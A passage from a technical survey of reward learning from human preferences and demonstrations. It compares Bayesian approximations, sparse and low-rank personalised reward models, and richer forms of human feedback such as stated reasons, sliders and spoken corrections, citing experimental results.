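ValueWalk is still slow on larger tasks. It took 2 to 19 hours to learn to balance a pole, swing up a pendulum or land a spacecraft, while an approximate method took 1 to 5 minutes. This delay is a particular problem when the algorithm chooses which demonstration to request next. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reran its sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

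### Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution

Sampling becomes easy if we assume that the posterior is a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and measures how sharply the log-posterior curves there. For comparisons, the covariance is

Σ = (prior precision + J)⁻¹,

where J is the Fisher information from the answers and the prior precision is the inverse of the prior's covariance. One matrix calculation replaces thousands of sampling steps. But Σ has d² entries and inverting a matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. A thousand weights need a million entries, which is manageable, while a million weights need a trillion.

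The Laplace approximation can also be poor when there are few answers. Suppose a weight has a standard normal prior, and a person answers five questions, each comparing two options that differ by 3 on the corresponding feature. If the person always picks the option that scores higher on that feature, the Laplace approximation gives a 4% chance that the weight is negative, while the true posterior gives about 0.5%. The true posterior is lopsided because consistent answers are much stronger evidence against negative weights than against large positive ones.

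Variational inference instead searches for the distribution of a chosen shape that comes closest to the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to demonstrations with a method called AVRIL, which avoids repeated planning but learns only a single estimate of Q, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, models the Q-values and their correlations with a normal distribution, then derives the uncertainty about rewards from it. They compared both methods with ValueWalk on 100 grid worlds with 64 cells each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time.

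| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Performance of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

Performance is scaled so that the best policy scores 100 and a random one scores 0. QVIRL lost little on average, but when the goal was to do well in the worst 10% of cases, its policies scored 50 against ValueWalk's 62. A normal distribution therefore seems to miss some of the unlikely possibilities in which a policy does badly. The true rewards were also drawn from a normal distribution, which favours QVIRL.

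QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from the screen image, and nearly matched a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty over rewards. Exact sampling is too slow to check the accuracy of QVIRL's intervals on these games.

### Gaussian processes depend on distances

For the mini-golf robot, Bıyık and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum. It treats the rewards of all the trajectories as jointly normal, with high correlation between trajectories that have similar features. This posterior still isn't exactly normal after a comparison, so they also used the Laplace approximation. Expectation propagation would have been more accurate but slower.

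N comparisons involve 2N trajectories, so the covariance matrix has 2N rows and columns. It has 160,000 entries after 200 comparisons and 100 million after 5,000, regardless of the number of features. More features increase the computation indirectly, because they can require many more comparisons.

To see why, suppose the similarity between two trajectories is exp(−θ × squared distance), as in the standard version of their formula. If the features are independent and have variance 1, the squared distance between two random trajectories averages 2d, where d is the number of features. If θ is set so that trajectories at this distance have a similarity of 0.5 with 4 features, the same θ gives a similarity of 0.04 with 19 features and almost zero with 100. An answer about one pair then provides almost no information about the others. A smaller θ would restore the similarity, but using it means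 assuming that the reward changes more slowly with each feature.

In tests on Driver and the tossing robot, the Gaussian process did better than a weighted sum when the true reward was curved. When the true reward was linear, the weighted sum learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. All these tests used two or four features.

### Learning the features once

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a way to sample rewards for Atari games. The method first trains a neural network to turn each screen image into 64 features. It then freezes the network and samples only the 64 weights that combine these features into a reward.

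The network learns from ranked demonstrations and from tasks that need no ranking, such as predicting the next image or working out which action came between two images. Without these extra tasks, it could learn features that fit the few rankings but miss what is important in the game.

Freezing the features also lets the program add them up over each demonstration once and store the totals. Suppose there are 12 demonstrations of 1,000 images each, and the network needs a million multiplications per image. Running the network again for each of 100,000 proposals would take 1.2 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. With stored totals, computing the features takes 1.2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, and evaluating all the proposals takes only about 77 million more.

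Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 comparisons (every possible pair of 12 demonstrations). Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. By the 3d rule, 100,000 steps with 64 weights provide at most about 500 independent samples, which is still plenty for many purposes.

The samples revealed a flaw that the average predicted reward would have hidden. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored zero in the actual game, yet its average predicted reward (102.5) was higher than that of the best of four trained policies (57.6), because the learned reward favoured long games. But in the worst 5% of samples, the do-nothing policy's predicted reward was −1,557 or lower, compared with 31.5 or lower for the trained policy.

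A wide posterior can mean that a policy's behaviour is unfamiliar rather than bad. In Breakout, a policy that played far better than the demonstrators also looked risky, because nobody had demonstrated anything like it. Brown and colleagues then added two correctly ranked games to the demonstrations, one by this policy and one by a policy that did nothing. After that, the strong policy no longer looked risky, but the policy that did nothing did.

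Bayesian REX doesn't measure uncertainty about the features themselves. If the frozen network's features leave out something the person cares about, drawing more samples of the last 64 weights can't reveal it. Standard Bayesian IRL also did significantly better than Bayesian REX on small problems when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

### A Kalman filter in 200 directions

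*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty about the weights in all layers of a network, but only along certain directions in weight space. Its standard reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units. If 17 numbers describe the robot's state, the model has 5,377 weights, and a full covariance matrix over them has 29 million entries. For the largest networks in the paper, with about two million weights, the matrix would have four trillion entries.

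PreferenceEKF writes the network's weights as

θ = A·z + θ*,

where θ* is a starting point, z contains 200 numbers and A translates changes in z into changes in all the weights. The covariance matrix of z has only 40,000 entries, however large the network is.

To find A, the method trains the network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights as it trains. It then extracts the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differ, and uses the final snapshot as θ*. Random directions can be used instead and require no initial comparisons. They worked less well for small subspaces but caught up as the number of directions grew.

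The posterior over z is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates it after each answer. Let p be the predicted chance that the person prefers A, and let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. H is the gradient of p with respect to z, written as a row, and V is the assumed noise in the answer. The update is

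K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V),

μ becomes μ + K(y − p), and Σ becomes Σ − KHΣ.

In the earlier example of the passenger with two weights, suppose each weight starts with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The feature difference is ψ = (2, −1), so p is 0.5 and H is p(1 − p)·ψ = (0.5, −0.25). Setting V to 0.25, the variance of an even choice, gives K = (0.89, −0.44). The passenger chose B, so y − p is −0.5, and the mean moves to (−0.44, 0.22), with less weight on speed and more on distance. The variance along ψ falls from 1 to 0.44, but the variance perpendicular to it stays at 1.

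The filter can then discard the answer, because μ and Σ summarise it. The other methods in the paper reprocess all earlier answers after each new one.

The paper uses a fixed V of 0.07, which makes the filter learn more than three times as much from a near-tie as the Bradley–Terry model justifies. It set V and the other noise settings by trial and error, and performance was sensitive to all of them. The filter overfitted when the assumed noise was too low and barely learned when it was too high.

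### Speed and accuracy

The main experiment used 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. For each task, a simulated person answered 60 questions in addition to the eight initial ones, and made mistakes in roughly 5 to 15% of them. Every method chose questions from a pool of 150,000 by information gain.

| Method | What it treats as uncertain | Running time | Accuracy compared with PreferenceEKF |
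|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 200 directions across the network | 12 min | — |
| Ensemble | Differences between five trained networks | About 5 times as long | Significantly worse |
| Laplace approximation | The whole network | 355 min | Significantly worse |
| Last-layer sampling | The final layer's weights | 780 min | No significant difference |

The paper reports a speed-up of more than 40 times over last-layer sampling. Last-layer sampling resembles Bayesian REX but retrains the rest of the network as answers come in, and its sampler needs hundreds of steps after each answer. The method's accuracy suggests that uncertainty about the earlier layers added little in these tasks.

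Accuracy here means the probability that the model assigns to the simulated person's answers in new comparisons. In a separate test with five networks per method, the typical probability was 80% for PreferenceEKF and 60% for the ensemble. With 100 networks each, it was 77% and 73%, so a larger ensemble closed most of the gap but required much more computation.

PreferenceEKF was faster in the comparison because the other methods retrain on old answers. When all methods were limited to a similar amount of computation per answer, the ensemble failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still worked but was slower than PreferenceEKF.

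Better uncertainty estimates did not clearly lead to better questions. PreferenceEKF learned slightly faster with active selection than with random questions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The rewards learned by all the active methods also produced policies of similar quality, about as good as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. This is a weak test of the rewards because the policies were trained on recorded behaviour, some of it from experts.

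### How 60 answers can train thousands of weights

Sixty answers provide at most 60 bits, far too few to determine 5,377 weights or even 200. Each answer narrows the posterior in one direction, as in the passenger example, so with 200 weights, at least 140 directions stay as uncertain as they were at the start.

The predictions can still be good because many different settings of a neural network's weights produce nearly the same rewards. The test questions also came from the same recorded behaviour as the training questions, so they mostly depended on the directions in weight space that the training answers had covered. In a new setting, predictions could depend much more on the remaining directions.

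Choosing 200 directions also rules out most possible networks before the first question. Like assuming that most weights are zero, this can reduce the number of answers needed, but only if a good reward lies close to the chosen directions. The method did well on three real robot tasks where successful attempts always counted as better than failed ones, but no method fitted the answers well when the labels came from many people. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups with opposite preferences.

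For camera images, the paper used a large pretrained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, then applied the filter only to a small network that takes those numbers as input. The paper doesn't show whether the approach works for reward models the size of today's large language models. The matrix A grows with the network, even though Σ doesn't. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing 200 directions would take 1.4 trillion numbers, and nobody knows whether 200 would be enough.

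## Can assumptions about the weights reduce the data needed?

PreferenceEKF could learn from 60 answers partly because it restricted the network to 200 directions, which ruled out most rewards in advance. A designer can also restrict the weights by assuming that each person cares about only a few features, or that different people's weights are combinations of a few common patterns. Alternatively, an algorithm can learn a short list of features to replace a long hand-written one. All of these approaches can save a lot of data, but only if their assumptions are roughly true.

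### Only a few features matter

Someone choosing a phone may care about its price and camera and ignore almost everything else. Yao and colleagues use this example to motivate sparse weights, where only k of the d weights are nonzero. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of nonzero weights, so identifying the right set takes at least 78 error-free answers. Estimating those weights to within ε = 0.1 takes at least another 30, for a total of at least 108. Without sparsity, the same precision takes at least 3,300 answers.

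With noisy answers, the rate improves from d/n to k·log(d/k)/n. In this example, the numerator falls from 1,000 to 46, so reaching the same error takes about 1/22 as many comparisons. Both rates ignore constant factors, so the real saving could be quite different.

The method that Yao and colleagues prove to be optimal fits the model separately to every possible set of 10 features. At a million fits per second, this would take eight billion years. A practical alternative is the ℓ1-regularised estimator, which minimises

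average negative log-likelihood + β·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The first term measures how badly the weights explain the answers, and the second adds a penalty of β for each unit of weight. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than β per unit. Irrelevant features improve the fit only by chance, and these improvements shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so β can shrink at the same rate.

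β has to exceed the largest chance improvement to keep out every irrelevant feature. This maximum is typically 1.8 standard errors with 10 irrelevant features and 3.4 with 1,000. Because the maximum grows so slowly with d, the error rate depends on d only through log d.

The table gives the number of comparisons needed in the example for two levels of squared error in the predicted reward differences, with all constants set to 1.

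| Method | Error rate | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity assumed | d/n | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Best possible with sparse weights | k·log(d/k)/n | 460 | 4,600 |
| ℓ1, weakly correlated features | k·log(d)/n | 690 | 6,900 |
| ℓ1, any correlations | √(k·log(d)/n) | 6,900 | 690,000 |

The true constants can be far from 1. The constant that Yao and colleagues prove for the third row is about 7,000 for one typical choice of the other parameters. The table therefore shows how the requirements grow, not how many comparisons are needed. The last row is a worst-case guarantee, and at high precision it is weaker than the guarantee without sparsity.

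### Why correlated features are hard to tell apart

The faster ℓ1 rate requires the restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that any weight vector concentrated on a few features must produce noticeable differences in reward across the comparisons. For two features whose differences have variance 1, the condition holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5.

A stricter version that is easier to check requires every correlation to be below 1/(32k), or 0.003 for k = 10. Even independent features have chance correlations of about 1/√n in n comparisons, so a typical pair would meet this limit only after about 100,000 comparisons.

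Suppose a person cares only about closeness to other cars, and speed has a correlation of 0.9 with closeness. If the features are normally distributed, a learner that puts all the weight on speed still predicts 86% of error-free answers. The ℓ1 penalty doesn't help it choose between the features, because it is the same whether a given amount of weight goes to closeness, to speed or is split between them. A few noisy answers can then determine which feature stays in the model. A list of 1,000 features may contain several such substitutes for each relevant one. Asking the person which feature matters could be quicker than collecting more comparisons.

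Sparsity also depends on how the designer defines the features. A person who cares only about speed has one nonzero weight if speed is one of the features. The same person may have 1,000 nonzero weights if every feature instead mixes speed with other quantities.

### Tests of sparse preference learning

In simulations with 100 independent features, the ℓ1 estimator beat ordinary maximum likelihood, especially with very sparse weights or few comparisons. Independent features are the easiest case, so Yao and colleagues also tested the method on language models, where nobody had designed the features to be sparse.

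They froze the model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights that turn its final features into a reward. The ℓ1 penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. On one of the two datasets, about 92 weights were nonzero with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. Since β fell at the same rate as the noise, chance alone should not have added more features. So probably well over 92 features are relevant, many of them only slightly.

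The baseline in this test had no penalty, and 800 comparisons can't determine 2,048 weights without a further constraint, so a different penalty might have provided part of the same gain. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, the improvement was just 0.9%, even at the best value of β.

### Simple rewards that change over time

Similar assumptions can help when learning from demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and even more can if the reward is allowed to change at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour.

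One of their methods finds the reward that changes the fewest times. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain all the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. This minimises the number of changes because a reward that explains a long period also explains any part of it.

The other method minimises the number of features. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action and 50 time steps, so the rewards form a table with 5,000 entries. If the same two features are enough at every step, we can describe the whole table with 100 values and 50 weights for each feature, or 300 numbers in total. The smallest number of features that works is the rank of the table. Minimising the rank is intractable in general, so Shehab and colleagues propose a convex approximation.

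Both methods choose among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Only the assumption determines which reward they choose, so if a person's preferences change often, the methods could make those preferences look steadier than they are.

### A few base rewards shared by many people

The table of weights can also have a column for each person instead of each time step. If its rank is K, each person's reward is a weighted sum of K base rewards. With 4,096 features, 1,000 people and eight base rewards, about 41,000 numbers are enough to specify all 4.1 million weights. Once the base rewards are known, a new person adds only eight weights to estimate.

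*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a method called PReF. With 40 answers per person, using more than about six base rewards brought little benefit. A new person had to answer only 10 to 20 questions, and 15 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Most of the training data came from language models playing the part of users, because existing datasets rarely include several people's judgments of the same pair of responses.

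In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons so that it could learn their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o response and one adapted to them. The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but not that the adaptation was personal. If most of the volunteers liked longer answers, for instance, responses adapted to one of them would have pleased the others too.

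*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and tests it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. With about four examples per new person, the model's accuracy was 71%, compared with 61% for a single shared reward.

A formatting error makes this result unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe's released code stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe started from.

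Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also found no benefit from LoRe on PRISM. LoRe predicted 60.0% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single shared reward. Their method, VRF, represents each person by a normal distribution that narrows as the person answers more questions, and gives more weight to the base rewards closest to this distribution. They tested it with one to nine answers from each new person.

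VRF predicted 61.8% of choices on PRISM, but some of this small gain may not come from personal weights. VRF's training also gives less influence to comparisons on which the base rewards disagree, and without this its accuracy was only 58.2%. VRF had a clearer advantage over a shared reward on synthetic users designed to disagree strongly (95.3% against 90.4%). PReF's accuracy was 94.4% on the synthetic users in its training data but only 81.1% on new ones.

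### Do personal weights help with real people?

Eldagla and colleagues tested this directly by splitting each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute. They used PRISM and a similar dataset, Community Alignment, from which they took 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each.

On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new comparisons three percentage points more accurately than the pretrained reward model, whether there was one base reward or 20. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted deviations for 60 new people, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 answers from each. These were never more accurate than the shared weights alone, and with five answers they were 1.2 points less accurate.

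The method does detect personal preferences in some cases. In one test with 60 synthetic users who had conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set of weights. The method also recovered artificial preferences that the researchers added to the PRISM data.

However, the researchers built these artificial preferences from the 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model uses to represent each response. The tests therefore can't show whether those numbers capture what real people disagree about. Such a model is normally trained on everyone's answers pooled together, which does little to preserve that information.

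The number of base rewards needed also depends on whether weights can be negative. LoRe requires nonnegative weights, so it needs two base rewards to represent two people with opposite tastes. A model that allows negative weights needs only one, and with one it predicted the synthetic users' choices as accurately as LoRe did with two (both 89%).

### Learning the features

In 2021, Katz and colleagues added a learned feature to the four hand-written ones for Driver. They trained it separately for each of 15 people, using 70 comparisons per person. On 75 further comparisons, the learned feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

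Adding more than one learned feature made little difference. This is not surprising for a single person, because a weighted sum of two learned features is itself one function of the driving, which a single network can learn. Even one learned feature adds many parameters, though. Its network had about 600, so Katz and colleagues trained 40 networks per person and kept the five that did best on another 30 comparisons.

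Additional learned features become useful when many people share them but weight them differently. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to produce such features, using comparisons labelled by who made them. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights.

The test used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn features without being told these properties. It worked best with 32 or more features, even though 13 would be enough in principle. About 30 answers from a new person were enough to adapt the model to them. With 10 answers and 32 features, it predicted around 70% of choices.

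Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who gave which answer, and refitted its final weights to each new person. The refitted models did no better than the original. Training on everyone's answers together may therefore lose the features on which people differ. This could partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights.

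It also matters how many people provide the training data. Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population. The main part of their bound is proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m),

where m is the number of people and n the number of answers from each. W measures how much the model's error varies within one person's answers, and B how much it varies between people. If W and B are both 1, 10 people with 100 answers each give 0.318, and unlimited answers from the same 10 people give 0.316. A thousand people with one answer each give 0.045. In practice, one answer reveals very little about a person's weights, so the bound is better read as a reason to recruit more people than as a reason to ask each only one question.

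*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds base rewards without knowing who made which comparison. It computes the directions in which the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses vary most across 550,000 comparisons, and uses the first 100 directions as base rewards.

Five answers can't determine 100 free weights. Luo and colleagues therefore weight each base reward by how well it explains the answers on its own. They tested this on five qualities of text, including humour and scientific rigour, rather than on individual people's preferences. The table shows the average accuracy with five answers per quality.

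| Reward model | Single reward | 100 random directions | 100 directions from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 71% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama3-8B | 84% | 88% | 93% |

The third column shows results for the better of two ways of drawing random directions. For Gemma-2B, most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from. With three answers, fewer base rewards sometimes worked better, probably because some directions fit by luck. Among 100 uninformative directions, about 12 would fit three answers perfectly, but only about three would fit five.

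### When the assumptions are wrong

If a person's 1,000 weights are all equal and the learner keeps only 10 of them, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true weights is 0.1. But sparsity can be a useful approximation even when no weight is zero. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, keeping the largest 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.97. The ℓ1 estimator can also add features it left out earlier, because β shrinks as answers accumulate.

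With fixed base rewards, more answers from the same person may not improve the estimate of their weights. If 36% of the squared length of a person's weight vector lies outside the combinations that the base rewards can form, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights can never exceed 0.8. Adding base rewards could raise this limit, but it requires new data from other people and adds weights to estimate for everyone.

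Fixed learned features, like those in Bayesian REX, have the same problem. They can leave out smoothness, for example, if nobody in the training data cares about it. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping hand-written features for things they know matter, as Katz and colleagues did for collisions. Barreto and colleagues suggest doing the same for safety and factual accuracy in language models.

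One way to check whether weights are specific to a person is to predict that person's choices with someone else's weights. In the synthetic population of Eldagla and colleagues, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's weights did. On the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, the difference was about zero.

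## Can people say more per answer, and cope with many features?

If we can't safely assume anything about the weights, the information has to come from the person, and an ordinary comparison provides at most one bit. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to get more information from each interaction by also asking people for their reasons, the strength of their preference, or corrections.

The table gives the most information that one answer can provide, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

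| Question | Possible answers | Most information |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 2 | 1.0 bits |
| Which is better, or are they about equal? | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| How much better, on a slider with 21 positions? | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Which is better, and which of 7 features mattered most? | 14 | 3.8 bits |
| Which is better, and which of 19 features mattered most? | 38 | 5.2 bits |
| Which is better, and which of 6 features mattered at all? | 128 | 7.0 bits |

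Actual answers provide much less information than this maximum, because people make mistakes and an algorithm can partly predict what they will say. A longer list raises the maximum for naming a feature, but it also takes more effort to consider.

### Asking which feature mattered most

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with the question of which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their simulated car had seven features: lane position, distance to the edge of the road, heading, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right lane, and a penalty for reversing. In their model, people are more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

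P(feature i) = exp(β·wᵢ·|ψᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β·wⱼ·|ψⱼ|).

The passenger in the hand-worked example chose B, which is slower than A but stays farther from the other car. Suppose the passenger adds that distance mattered most. With β = 1, the probability of this answer is 0.12 under the hurried weights, 0.40 under the balanced weights and 0.73 under the cautious weights. If we treat the answer as independent evidence, as Basu and colleagues do, the probability of the cautious weights rises from 0.58 to 0.75.

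But B is better than A only on distance, so anyone who chose B for a reason would have named distance, and the passenger's answer adds nothing to the choice itself. The extra question is useful only when the chosen trajectory is better on several features, which is more common when there are many features. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model that counts only reasons consistent with the choice.

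In simulations with up to 40 questions, asking for the reason led to more accurate weights and lower regret. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten new traffic scenes, they preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time. With the extra question, though, people give two answers each time, so the result doesn't show that the method saves them time.

People also made better comparisons when they had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimated rationality coefficient rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.5, this would raise the share of correct answers from 69% to 94%. The algorithm favoured pairs that differ in only a few features, because these make the reason more informative. Such pairs are probably also easier to compare.

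The method requires features that people can understand. A driver can say that speed mattered most, but nobody can say which of the 512 numbers that a neural network extracts from an image mattered most.

### Sliders

In 2021, Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice between two trajectories with a slider that shows how much better one is. Their model of a person who makes no mistakes puts the slider at

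(R(A) − R(B)) / (α·δ),

cut off at −1 and 1. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and α measures how large a difference the person needs before pushing the slider all the way.

An error-free choice rules out the weights on one side of a flat surface. An error-free slider position between the two ends rules out all weights except those on a flat surface. With 10 weights, ten such slider answers about sufficiently different pairs would determine the direction of w exactly, while ordinary comparisons would take at least 30 answers to reach ε = 0.1.

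Real people place a slider less precisely than the main simulations assumed. In a pilot study with three people, the best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. With that much noise, about a third of answers would be off by more than 0.35. For the ten-feature version of Driver, the table adds the slider results to the earlier ones, in which simulated people chose a trajectory or called the two about equal.

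| Selection rule | Cosine similarity, choice | Cosine similarity, slider | Share of the best reward, choice | Share of the best reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 97% | 100% |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 94% | 97% |

Random questions with a slider did nearly as well as carefully chosen questions without one. Sliders still helped when the noise was 0.3, though every method did worse. With only four features, sliders helped less, which suggests that richer answers become more useful as features are added.

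Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, using eight features for the robot that serves drinks. After ten questions, the rewards learned from sliders predicted people's later answers significantly better than those learned from choices. But people did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found sliders harder to use (3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for ease, against 4.5 to 4.6 for choices). Ten questions of either kind were probably enough to find a good trajectory among the 120 available, so the more accurate weights had little effect on behaviour.

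### Saying which features matter at all

A person can also mention every feature that affected a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people compare two mushrooms overall, then on each feature, and then describe what mattered. The algorithm assumes that the features they leave out did not affect the choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and adds the new pair as a training example with the same answer.

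Suppose someone prefers a mild, heavy mushroom to a zesty, light one and mentions only the flavour. The algorithm then adds a comparison in which a mild, light mushroom is preferred to a zesty, heavy one. With six features and only one mentioned, the other five can be swapped in 2⁵ = 32 ways (including no swap), so one answer yields up to 32 training examples. If all six features matter, none can be swapped and the answer yields only one example.

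Swapping also breaks up misleading correlations. In the example of the large red box, if someone mentions only size, swapping produces a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. But if a person forgets to mention a feature that mattered, each swap repeats the mistake.

In a weighted sum, comparing each feature separately reveals only the sign of its weight. If someone prefers the size of one mushroom, we learn whether larger is better, but we still need the overall comparison to learn how much size matters relative to colour. Comparing every feature also takes d extra answers per pair, which would be tedious with 19 features.

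In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons whether one, three or all six features affected the reward, and its advantage was largest with one. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where real people wrote descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and found similar results. These people knew exactly which features counted because the researchers had given them a reward function to follow. People judging by their own taste may find it harder to say which features count.

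People who compared each feature separately found the task harder and took longer than those who made only overall comparisons. Those who also described what mattered did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer, despite having more to do. Each group had only 12 people, all different, so this could easily be chance.

### Starting from a demonstration

One demonstration can replace many comparisons. In 2019, Palan and colleagues measured how many on three simulated tasks with three or four features each. The table shows how many questions their volume-removal method needed without a demonstration to be as accurate as it was with one demonstration and ten questions.

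| Task | Features | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 35 |
| Reaching robot arm | 3 | 20 |

On the robot arm, starting with three demonstrations led to slower learning than starting with one. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, so starting with three makes the algorithm assign more probability to the wrong weights.

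Their formula may add to the problem. It makes the posterior after a demonstration proportional to exp(β·w·φ) and omits the normalising sum over alternatives. The most probable weights then point in the direction of the demonstrated features. If a driver demonstrates trajectory A, with features (4, 2) for speed and distance, the estimated weights are (0.89, 0.45). Adding 10 to every trajectory's distance feature would not change any choice, but it would move the estimate to (0.32, 0.95). Later comparisons can correct such errors, but each further demonstration strengthens them.

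Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in every question. The person ranked all three options, and if they ranked another option first, it replaced the demonstration. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In Driver, ten of these questions worked better than 25 questions without the third option.

Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred how the arm behaved after the combined method. After training on demonstrations alone, in many cases the arm never reached for the target because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. People did not find the combined method easier, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

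### Corrections explained in words

A person correcting a machine while it moves only needs to react to what is wrong. But a physical correction usually changes several features. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also moves away from the lane centre, and an algorithm given only the steering may infer that the driver dislikes staying in lane.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let people explain a correction while making it, for example by saying "Stay away from the cones!". A language model estimates which features the person means, how much each weight should change, and how clear the instruction is. The method then updates each weight by

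(s·Δ + μ) / (Λ·s + 1),

where Δ is the change in the feature caused by the correction and μ is the change in the weight suggested by the words. The variance s is large when the words are vague, which gives the physical correction more influence. Λ is small for features the person means and large for the others, so the other weights hardly move.

Suppose the correction raises the distance to the cone by 1 and lowers the lane feature by 0.5. With a prior variance of 1 and no words, the cone weight rises by 1 and the lane weight falls by 0.5. Now suppose the words suggest raising the cone weight by 2, s is 1, and Λ is 1 for the cone and 100 for the lane. The cone weight then rises by 1.5 and the lane weight falls by only 0.005.

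The simulations used up to six driving features. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the weights was 0.59 with corrections alone, 0.30 when the words only selected which weights to change, and 0.08 with the full method. In the most complex scene, using only the words for the update did as well as the full method (0.20 against 0.21).

This changed when 15 non-expert drivers used a real steering wheel. They said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any single feature, and one driver told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The full method produced driving significantly closer to the target behaviour than either words or corrections alone. The drivers ranked it highest but did not find it significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues had shown them the behaviour to teach, so the study does not test how well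 people can explain their own preferences.

### Splitting the problem

People can also give information about a few weights at a time, instead of giving more information about all of them at once. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies this to designers who set weights by hand. The designer tunes a separate set of weights for each training environment, and an algorithm combines the sets. Normally the designer has to find one set that works in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another.

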